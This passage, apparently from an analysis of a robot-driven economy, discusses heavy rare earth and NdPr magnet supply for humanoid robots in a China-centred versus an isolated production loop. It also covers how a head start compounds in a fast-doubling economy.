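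The supply of heavy rare earths is a weakness for both loops, because China depends on Myanmar for many of them and an isolated loop would have almost none. Both loops could do without them if robot joints stay as cool as Alden assumes.

Binder points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. A temporary magnet shortage could therefore matter a lot between rivals, even if it made little difference to the world by 2050. The isolated side could best protect itself by having the design that uses the least NdPr ready in advance. At 0.09 kilograms of NdPr per robot, the oxide refined outside Chinese control in 2025 would be enough for 77 million humanoids a year, nearly as many as China could build with ordinary magnets.
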